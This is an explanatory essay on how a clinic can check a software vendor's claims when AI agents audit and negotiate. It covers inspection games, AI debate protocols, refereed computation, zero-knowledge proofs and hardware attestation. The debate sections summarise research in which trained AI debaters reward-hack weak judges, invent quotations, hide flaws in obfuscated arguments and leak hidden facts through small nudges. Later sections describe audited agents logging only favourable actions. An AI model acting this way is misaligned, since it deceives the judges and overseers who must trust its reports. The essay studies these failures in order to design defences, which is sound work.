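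An AI agent does not need a bonus, but the company that runs it pays for the computing and may save money by having it read fewer logs. The argument is therefore still relevant to whoever supplies the auditor. It is weaker against an inspector who cares about getting the answer right, because the neutral investigator in the model cares only about pay.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a different case for advocates by comparing an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposed parties. Even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, listening to them is strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them. When the evidence is inconclusive, the arbitrator can then rule against the party that ought to have had proof. In the vendor example, if vendors of this kind have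 records 95% of the time, silence should lower the clinic's estimate to about $11,400, but if they have records only half the time, the estimate should be $17,500. Shin's 1996 version of the paper adds that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

But Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that Shin's two parties each get an independent signal about the facts, while the investigating arbitrator gets only one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the second signal, which a clinic could also get by hiring two neutral investigators.

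### When another informant makes things worse

Rival informants can also discourage each other from gathering information. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that experts invest less in costly evidence when there are other experts, even opposed ones. A vendor with a good service keeps logs partly because the clinic will think less of the service if the vendor has nothing to show. If a competitor would have exposed a bad service, its silence reassures the clinic, and the vendor needs its own logs less. In the example above, the estimate after silence was $14,300 without a competitor and $16,000 with a half-informed one, so a log that proves the service is worth $30,000 gains the vendor $15,700 in the first case and $14,000 in the second.

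This resembles free-riding, except that opponents have no common goal that one could leave the other to pursue. The clinic may learn more from one biased expert who investigates thoroughly than from several who do not. The result depends on the expert's payoff rising in proportion to the decision maker's estimate. That is reasonable for a vendor whose price follows the clinic's estimate, but less so for one that either wins or loses the contract.

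Disclosing a fact can also be costly even when the informant already has it. The vendor may need lawyers to redact its logs, or may reveal trade secrets. In their 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues find that an extra informant then makes the others disclose less, and the decision maker can end up worse off, even if the informants are opposed. A vendor would consider paying to disclose only if the clinic would otherwise undervalue it. If the vendor is undecided, an extra informant leads it to stay silent, because it expects the other evidence to correct the clinic's estimate at least partly.

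The effect reverses when someone may later discover concealment and punish it. A vendor that is unsure whether to conceal its evidence would look better than it should by staying silent, but it expects other evidence to correct that impression. Each informant then discloses more because the others do, and the decision maker always benefits from adding another informant. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years as a real example of such a penalty. For the clinic, a rival informant is therefore a safer addition if there is already an enforceable penalty for withholding logs.

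### When the evidence can be false

These results change when the parties can forge evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed and fully informed parties who can lie but lose more the bigger the lie. Each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision maker learns only part of the truth. The parties would convey nothing if they lost nothing by lying, and would reveal everything if they could not lie. When the two are evenly matched, the decision maker follows whichever makes the more extreme claim.

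Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that a second informed party helps the decision maker if it loses enough by lying, because it then restrains the first party without adding much distortion. But a sufficiently sceptical decision maker may do better with just one source. A clinic that invites its vendor's competitor to report on the vendor should therefore make sure that the competitor loses something if it makes false accusations.

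Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, work out what such distortion costs. Suppose the clinic and the vendor disagree about a refund for downtime. Both know the correct amount, but the arbiter knows only that it averages $10,000. In thousands of dollars, presenting a case costs

2 + ½ (claim − truth)².

If the correct refund is between $8,000 and $12,000, neither side finds it worthwhile to testify, and the arbiter awards $10,000. If the correct refund is $15,000, only the clinic testifies. It claims about $15,980, and the arbiter, who expects the exaggeration, awards $15,000. The clinic spends almost $500 on an exaggeration that doesn't mislead the arbiter, but an honest claim would have won it a smaller refund.

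Emons and Fluet compare letting the parties decide who testifies with letting the arbiter decide whom to hear. Arbiter control is better when errors matter very little or a great deal. Party control can be better when errors are not too serious and testimony is expensive. A refund dispute may meet those conditions, but an outage that endangers patients probably does not.

The results assume that bigger lies cost more. Emons and Fluet give the example of expert witnesses who charge more the more they distort the truth. A language model costs about the same to run whether its account is true or false, so the cost of lying has to come from something else, such as legal liability or a damaged reputation.

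An auditor with no evidence of its own may still attack the other side's. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a lawyer who questions an opponent's evidence to suggest that the opponent has hidden something. With the evidence held fixed, this shifts some of the court's errors from favouring the party that testified to favouring the party that asked the questions, without reducing errors overall. Parties also have less reason to gather evidence, because even honest testimony may fail under questioning, so the court's decisions get worse overall. Giving the questioned party a right of reply reduces errors for any given evidence, but parties are still discouraged from gathering it. If the clinic's agent claims that a log has suspicious gaps, the vendor's agent should therefore have a chance to explain them before anyone decides.

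### How often to audit

Much of this depends on penalties, and a penalty deters only if someone looks. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. Suppose the vendor gains $8,000 by reporting false uptime. The clinic audits with some probability, an audit detects a false report with some probability, and detection costs the vendor a penalty. Misreporting doesn't pay if

audit probability × detection rate × penalty ≥ $8,000.

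If the clinic's agent detects 50% of false reports and the penalty is $40,000, the clinic has to audit 40% of the time. If the agent detects only 20%, the clinic has to audit every time. At 10%, even auditing every time is not enough unless the penalty is at least $80,000, which may be more than a small vendor can pay.

The clinic may also be unwilling to keep auditing. Suppose an audit costs $800 and a successful one recovers the $8,000 that the clinic overpaid, with the rest of the penalty going elsewhere. If the vendor never cheats, each audit wastes $800, so the clinic stops. Once it stops, the vendor has every reason to cheat. Neither "always honest" nor "always cheating" is stable. In equilibrium the vendor cheats just often enough to make an audit worth its cost:

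cheating probability × 0.5 × $8,000 = $800.

The vendor therefore cheats 20% of the time, and the clinic audits 40% of the time. The clinic loses $1,600 on average. If it could commit to auditing slightly more than 40% of the time, the vendor would stop cheating and the clinic would spend only about $320 on audits.

A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating. If it doubles to $80,000 and the clinic's refund stays the same, the clinic needs to audit only 20% of the time to keep the vendor indifferent, but the vendor still cheats 20% of the time. But if an AI agent cuts the cost of an audit from $800 to $80, with the same detection rate, the cheating probability falls to 2%. This is probably the best economic argument for using agents as auditors, though it assumes that the vendor does not use agents to make false records harder to detect.

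The clinic could also solve the problem by committing to audits in advance. It might prepay for a fixed number, or let an outside body choose the dates at random. Setting its own agent to audit 40% of the time would work only if the vendor believed the clinic would keep that setting after a few clean years. An auditor that serves many clinics has a stronger reason to keep looking, because if it became known as lax, every vendor it checks would be more tempted to cheat. It can also weigh the $800 cost of an audit against the benefit to all of those clinics, whereas a single clinic counts only its own refund.

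## Does a debate between AI agents help a weaker judge?

An audit that finds something usually leads to an argument. The clinic's agent reports a nine-hour outage, the vendor's agent replies that it was planned maintenance, and a manager who can't read a server log has to decide who is right. AI safety researchers have studied a similar situation because they expect AI systems to do work that their human supervisors cannot check, and want those supervisors to be able to recognise bad work anyway. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less or is less able. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

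The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*, Irving and his co-authors themselves treated this as an assumption that may fail in a particular setting. The reasoning is that an opponent can refute a false claim by finding a single check that it fails. Suppose the vendor's agent argues that the contract does not count maintenance as downtime. The opposing agent replies that this applies only with a week's notice, and that the vendor gave two days' notice. The manager can't read the log, but can check the date on the vendor's email.

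### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little time could use debate to decide questions far too hard to work out alone. But their honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires. The simplest has three steps:

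1. Debater A writes out its whole computation, ending with its answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If it is right, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

Suppose the vendor's agent is debater A. For each of the year's 525,600 minutes, it writes a line with the running total of minutes of downtime. The clinic's agent repeats the count and objects to line 88,000, early on March 3, where the log shows the servers down but the total does not rise. The judge reads the log entry and the totals before and after it. An honest count that reaches the right figure passes this check at every line, while a count that reaches a wrong figure must have at least one wrong line, which an honest opponent can find.

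Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this debate with cross-examination, because the judge can question separate copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. The idea came from research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*.

Debate is useful when some steps need human judgement, such as deciding what counts as downtime. An ordinary program could count the minutes without any debate. Many of the standard methods for proving computations correct do not work when the computation has to consult a person.

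People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol in which A predicts what people would say. In their example, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning, and A predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the proof assumes that shifting every prediction by at most *δ* shifts the probability of the final answer by less than *K* × *δ*, for some number *K*.

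The number of human ratings depends on *K* but not on the length of the task. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol as written needs almost 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect differences of about 1 in 600. Anyone running a real debate would have to accept a much looser match, which the proof would not cover.

### Flaws that nobody can find

These protocols require A to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which takes a lot of work for a large piece of software or a long contract. In recursive versions of debate, A instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, B challenges one, and A splits that one further. This saves work but lets a dishonest debater use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate.

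Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, including one false step that looks like the others. A judge who samples 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. An opponent who knows that the conclusion is wrong, but not why, has a 0.1% chance of challenging the false step. The judge can't side with an opponent just for insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, because then every long honest argument would lose too.

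*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but may have no practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which. Such arguments also arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

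In prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a human can judge.

Take the 1,000 steps again, split into ten blocks of 100. The estimator knows that one block contains the flaw but not which, so it rates each block 90% likely to be sound. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for some block, it gains 10 points when the block is sound and loses 90 when it is not. On average it gains

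0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

A prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. But a prover that planted the flaw could pick a sound block every time and collect the 10 points. In the proof, the estimator can therefore consult the prover's strategy when it works out the probabilities. A developer who trains both debaters can easily arrange this, since they can be copies of one model.

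Honest provers with fragile arguments are at a disadvantage, because an estimator can attack a true claim by rating many of its subclaims slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the claim certain to fail if no two errors occur together.

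As *ρ* rises, the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks, and the estimator needs more computation to keep a dishonest prover's reward below that amount. The protocol rejects true arguments that are too fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. A truthful vendor whose case depended on every monthly record could lose this way, and would do better to find a second source of evidence. The 2025 version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now coauthors of the paper, found and fixed the mistake.

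### People and AI models as judges

Early experiments gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when both debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but helped less reliably when the judge had the same information. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but not as consultants trained to do the same.

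Carro and colleagues tested both people and AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar science and technology such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people took part. In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

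The improvement in debate is probably real, but people still did only slightly better than a coin toss afterwards, and with 92 people even that margin could be luck. They started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. However, in a larger pool of judgements, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so a clinic could act on confident verdicts and seek more evidence for the rest.

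AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did, and some got worse. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 47.5%. The larger models were still far more accurate than the human judges, probably because the facts were already in their training data, which also left the debate little to add. The vendor's March log won't be in any model's training data, so an AI judge in the clinic's dispute may be more like the human judges.

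In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of the five model pairs, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

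Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic gave an opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a clinic could test both conditions with little effort before relying on a debate. It could plant known faults in old logs, then see whether its critic finds them and whether its judge looks at the lines the critic cites.

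### Debaters that learn the judge's weaknesses

The debaters in these two studies were not trained against the judge. In such training, a model may learn to please the judge instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge.

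Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which received the share of the reward that the solver did not. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters when nobody knows the true answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

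But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solver was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words or fewer, and think that without such restrictions a debater will normally learn to fool the judge. However, the limits also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference with untrained debaters. Replies may therefore matter most when the critic has learned to deceive the judge.

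In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave a critic the true answers during training. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This is some evidence against the hope that truth has a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence for it. Models debating moral and other subjective questions won more often when they defended views they already held. But the judge also favoured whoever spoke second.

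A judge's consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If a judge gets 10% of questions wrong at random, a majority vote over three independent judgements reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But if the judge always accepts one bad argument, such as that night-time outages never count, repeating the judgement does not help, and a dishonest debater can steer every debate to that argument. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. They suggest varied juries as a remedy, although a larger jury does not help if its members share the same error.

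Carro and colleagues found some evidence that juries help when the judges are people. When they combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Voting produced no significant gain among AI judges. Discussion made panels slightly worse when every judge ran on the same model, but it improved panels of seven judges that ran on different models.

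### What else the judge learns

Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, debaters can influence what else the judge believes by choosing which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The side arguing that it is unsafe can win honestly with evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but may also blame the maintenance crew, though nobody debated whether the crew was at fault.

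Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which debater A predicts human judgements. The opponent has to tolerate small errors, so A can nudge each prediction up or down to signal a hidden fact. When *K* is 1, nudges of less than 1 in 2,400 barely affect who wins. But the information that the judge could extract from them grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the nudge size, until it reveals the whole fact.

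They propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds as well as the error in a single round. Over 100 rounds, this catches nudges ten times smaller, but it gives the judge more work. It would not stop a debater from choosing true evidence selectively, as in the bridge example.

In a debate about the March outage, the vendor's agent could choose true facts that win the debate and also make a competitor look unreliable. The clinic's agent could accidentally reveal how much the clinic depends on the booking system by arguing hardest about that system's failures. From this, the vendor could perhaps tell how much the clinic would pay.

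### Can the clinic and the vendor debate?

Debate research assumes that the two sides are strictly opposed, have similar abilities and have access to the same facts, and that the judge is a third party. None of these assumptions holds for the clinic's purchase.

The clinic and the vendor both want a deal, so the clinic's agent may prefer to accept a discount rather than report a fault. The clinic could have a separate agent, with no part in the sale, search for faults, and pay its operator for each one that a judge confirms. Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a reward would create real opposition. They told their critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating the solver, and it learned to attack solutions whether or not they were correct. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, so the clinic should expect some empty objections. The vendor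 could also bribe the operator by offering more than the clinic pays, which was not possible in the experiment.

Unequal access to the facts is a more serious problem. In the cross-examination protocol, B finds the false step by redoing the computation, so it needs the same log as A. If the vendor supplies a log that omits the March outage, the clinic's agent can redo the count perfectly and find nothing wrong. The experiments in which debate helped with hidden information do not solve this problem, because only the judge lacked the information. A critic that has seen no more than the manager is also unlikely to meet Elasky and colleagues' first condition.

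The best solution is for the clinic and the vendor to agree on access before any dispute, either by giving the clinic's agent the raw logs or by paying an outside service to monitor the software. If they haven't, the judge can treat a missing log as evidence against the vendor. This could work for uptime and perhaps for the code, but not for the promise about later prices.

Differences in ability are easier to reduce. The parties could agree to use the same model with equal computing power and word limits, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments. Prover-estimator debate can handle a prover that hides flaws, but only if the estimator can consult the prover's strategy, and the vendor is unlikely to hand over its agent to allow this.

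Chen and colleagues remove the second debater and have a single AI system prove its answer to a much weaker judge. Their protocols require that the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the steps were wrong. A false conclusion therefore needs many false steps, which are easier to find than one. If more than 5% of 1,000 steps have to be false, a judge who samples 20 finds at least one about 64% of the time, and a judge who samples 60 does so about 95% of the time. This makes up for a weak opponent, but the judge still needs a log to check each sampled step against the facts.

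The last gap is that the clinic is both a party and the judge. This does no harm while the clinic is only deciding whether to buy, since it bears the consequences of a wrong decision. It could even run the debate itself, with one of its agents arguing for the purchase and another against. The two agents would be equally able and equally informed, but neither could use a file that the vendor never sent.

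A dispute over a refund still needs a judge whom both sides trust, though debate could leave that judge with only an email or one line of a log to read. If the judge is an AI model, the vendor may bring disputes with hundreds of customers before it and learn which bad arguments succeed, while the clinic may appear only once. Drawing judges at random from a varied panel, and testing them on cases with known answers, would make this harder for the vendor. Someone other than the vendor and the clinic would have to choose the panel and write the tests.

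## Which claims can be proved without trusting either side?

A debate needs a judge who can weigh an argument, but if the clinic and the vendor disagree only about the result of a computation, they can use an old laptop to settle it without trusting each other.

The first of the vendor's four claims is that the quote follows the published formula. When every input is public, checking this takes only arithmetic. Suppose instead that the formula includes a forecast. The price is $6,000, plus $900 for each of the 20 clinicians, plus 10 cents for each appointment that a forecasting program expects next year. The vendor's agent runs the program on the clinic's past bookings, gets 60,000 appointments and quotes $30,000. The clinic's agent runs the same program on the same bookings and gets 45,000, which would make the price $28,500, so at least one of the agents has made a mistake or is lying.

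### Halving the disagreement

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a method for a client with a weak computer that hires several servers without knowing which are honest. The two rival parties' agents can take the place of the servers.

1. Each agent runs the program and, after every step, computes a hash of the program's state, meaning everything it holds in memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes.
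2. The agents agree on state 0, because they started from the same bookings, and disagree on state 1,024. The referee asks both for the fingerprint of state 512.
3. If the two fingerprints match, the agents first diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.
4. After ten rounds, one step remains. The agents agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so the referee runs that step and sees who is right.

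If the vendor's agent went wrong at step 701, the referee would ask about states 512, 768, 640, 704 and so on. It would end with a match at state 700 and a mismatch at 701. A billion-step program needs only 30 rounds.

Each fingerprint also commits an agent to its account, because nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint and so the agent can't change its account once it sees where the search is heading. The agents can build the fingerprints as Merkle trees, in which each pair of entries has a joint fingerprint, each pair of those fingerprints has another, and so on up to a single one at the top. To prove one entry out of a million, an agent shows the entry and 20 fingerprints, so the referee never has to load the whole memory.

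The referee reaches the correct result if at least one party is honest. The clinic knows that its own agent ran the program properly, so it can rely on the outcome whatever the vendor does, and the same is true for the vendor. Anyone can also repeat the referee's single step, so a biased referee would be easy to expose.

The guarantee does not protect people outside the deal. If both agents report the same false number, perhaps to mislead the clinic's insurer, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks it. The guarantee also requires both sides to have the same inputs, which is often the harder condition to meet.

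### Honest answers that differ

The forecasting program might be a neural network, whose state can take up many gigabytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to such programs. In a dispute about how someone trained a model, Verde finds the first training step at which the parties diverged, then the first operation within that step at which they diverged, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The parties send up to 100 fingerprints at once, because this is quicker than searching by halves over more rounds. If they save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

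Rounding causes more trouble because the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at each step, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest parties can end up with different fingerprints, and the referee would wrongly convict one of them.

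Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces every chip to add in the same order. This made a billion-parameter model 58% slower to run on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) and 374% slower to train on a smaller GPU. The library also works only when each party uses a single GPU, which rules out the largest models. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts any result within a set margin of error for each operation, so both parties can use their chips at full speed. It narrows a dispute to one operation. A cheat could still shift results slightly within the margin, although *TAO* reports that its method withstood test attacks.

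### Proofs from private data

Refereed delegation doesn't work if the vendor bases its forecast on other clinics' bookings, because the vendor can't hand those over. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation has a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the records and the program, then proves that this program, run on these records, gives 60,000. Random questions test the proof, so no opponent has to repeat the computation.

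*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks of such proofs. One, the sumcheck protocol, checks the value of a very long sum. For 1,024 terms it takes ten rounds, the same number as the search for a disputed step. In each round the vendor sends a simple polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 should be the sums of the two halves. The clinic checks that these add up to the stated total. It then picks a random number and asks the vendor to justify the polynomial's value at that number. After the first round, this value should equal a sum of only 512 terms, each combining two of the original terms.

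If the stated total is false, the polynomial must be false too, or the two halves would not add up to that total. A false polynomial of low degree agrees with the true one at only a few points. The clinic's random number will almost certainly not be one of those points, so the vendor must then defend another false statement, about a sum half as long. After ten rounds the statement concerns a single value, which the clinic can check against the commitment. If the polynomials have degree 2 and the clinic picks from about 2.1 billion numbers, a false total goes undetected with a probability of at most 20 in 2.1 billion, or roughly one in 100 million. To keep the records private, the vendor mixes random numbers into everything it reveals.

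Proofs about language models now require much less computation. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead of a proof at no less than 10,000 times the original computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that an open model with 32 billion parameters produced a given text from a given prompt. For 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof takes 92.5 seconds to produce on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Across the texts Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

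Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the model, so a company with a secret model could not use them for long. The provider also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version's most likely next token differs from the original's about 14% of the time.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which does keep the model secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks one token by default. It does not check the random sampling used to generate text, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. Each commitment also supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs.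 A later design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes this kind of limit.

The clinic might find such proofs more useful for checking its own supplier than for checking the vendor. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with a weaker agent got worse prices and did not notice. If the clinic pays a negotiation service for a strong model, a proof could show that the service has not swapped in a cheaper one.

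The main limit on proving the price claim is the data. A vendor that adds fictitious bookings to its records before committing to them can still give a valid proof of an inflated forecast.

### What a signature adds to a log

The claim of 99.9% uptime has the same weakness. The vendor can sign its log with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. If the vendor also lodges a hash, or fingerprint, of each day's log with an outside timestamping service, it can't secretly change March's entries in December. This takes very little computing time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash roughly 96 gigabytes of model data on a computer with an Apple M3 chip, and a log with one short line for every minute of the year is about 2,000 times smaller.

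A log entry can be false even when its signature and timestamp are valid. For example, the vendor's monitoring program could write "up" at 2 a.m. on March 3 while the servers are down. Signing still helps, because if the clinic later finds evidence of the outage, the vendor can't plausibly deny that it sent the log. That makes a penalty for false reports easier to enforce.

The clinic could collect its own evidence by asking the server for a signed reply every minute. A signed reply proves that the server was working, but a missing one proves little, because the clinic may never have sent the request or its own connection may have failed. An outside monitor could settle the question, but only if both sides trusted it. To avoid relying on a single monitor, they could use several, with each side choosing some of them.

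The vendor may also have good reasons not to hand over the whole log, which could contain other customers' activity. Selective disclosure lets it reveal chosen parts of a record while proving that they belong to the whole. The vendor puts the year's 525,600 minutes into a Merkle tree and gives the clinic the top fingerprint. It can then reveal any single minute by sending the entry and 20 fingerprints, which total 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could also show that the log records no more than 525 minutes of downtime, without revealing any entries.

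The clinic's agent should choose which entries to open, starting with those from the minutes when its own bookings failed. Otherwise, the agent being audited could prove only its favourable actions. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists this tactic, called partial logging, among the ways to attack systems based on proof.

### What secure hardware can confirm

The third claim is that the vendor built the delivered program from the code that reviewers examined. If the clinic has the program file, it can compute the fingerprint itself. It can't do this for the part that runs on the vendor's servers, and an ordinary signature doesn't help. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, points out that having a key shows that someone controls a secret, not which program is running.

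Hardware attestation is meant to fill this gap. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner normally can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes its fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The clinic can then compile the reviewed code and check whether the resulting program has the same fingerprint. This works only if the vendor uses reproducible builds, in which the same code always produces an identical file.

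Attestation is fast, as Xia and colleagues note, but it requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected area. The vendor could run the private forecast there with a small fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof needs. Hu and Rong warn of tampering in the supply chain and of side channels, through which a chip's timing or power use can reveal secrets. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of several widely used kinds of secure hardware and could forge attestations. In this dispute, the vendor or the cloud company it pays has that physical access. Attestation therefore protects the clinic better against a remote hacker than against a determined vendor.

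### Proving the point in dispute

A valid proof can still fail to bring the two sides together if it concerns something they never disagreed about. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate what a product is worth to the buyer from different data. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the value as the seller estimates it, *m*ₛ. The buyer insists on a share *σ* of its own estimate, *m*ᵦ. They can trade at the seller's price only if

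(1 − *η*) × *m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*) × *m*ᵦ.

Suppose the vendor and the clinic both follow a rule that the clinic should keep 20% of the software's value. The vendor thinks the software is worth $37,500 a year to the clinic, so it asks $30,000. The clinic thinks it is worth $30,000, so it will pay at most $24,000. They can't agree on a price because they disagree about the software's value, so the vendor wouldn't narrow the $6,000 gap by proving that its agent followed the 20% rule.

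The vendor could narrow the gap by proving that its records from similar clinics show large savings. The clinic's agent may then raise its estimate and accept a higher price. Proof that the vendor's agent follows the rule would instead protect the clinic from being charged whatever the agent thinks it will pay.

Proof may also change what each principal tells its agent to do. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove its restraint charges as much as it profitably can, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, it does so, the buyer demands only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. This outcome depends heavily on the assumption that all of the seller's restraint earns future goodwill with proof, but only a fifth does without it. Xie has no real-market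 data to test this.

Sellers may supply too little proof, because they pay for it while others share the benefits. Suppose a proof costs a software vendor $500, earns it $300 in extra profit and saves a clinic an $800 audit. Together they would gain $600, but the vendor would lose $200, so it won't supply the proof unless the clinic contributes. Sellers can also supply too much proof. If the vendor spends $1,000 on evidence that persuades the clinic to pay $3,000 more for software it would have bought anyway, the vendor gains $2,000 but the two together lose $1,000.

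Xie suggests that a buyer could also prove it has a price limit without revealing how much it values the product. The clinic might prove that its agent has no authority to pay $30,000, while keeping the $24,000 figure secret. The vendor would learn that the agent's instructions rule out paying $30,000, but not whether the clinic would change them if the talks failed.

### Deposits, reviews and limits

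Protocols for agents that deal with strangers also rely on weaker evidence than proofs. Hu and Rong compare six bases for trust, which would take these forms in the clinic's purchase:

| Basis of trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
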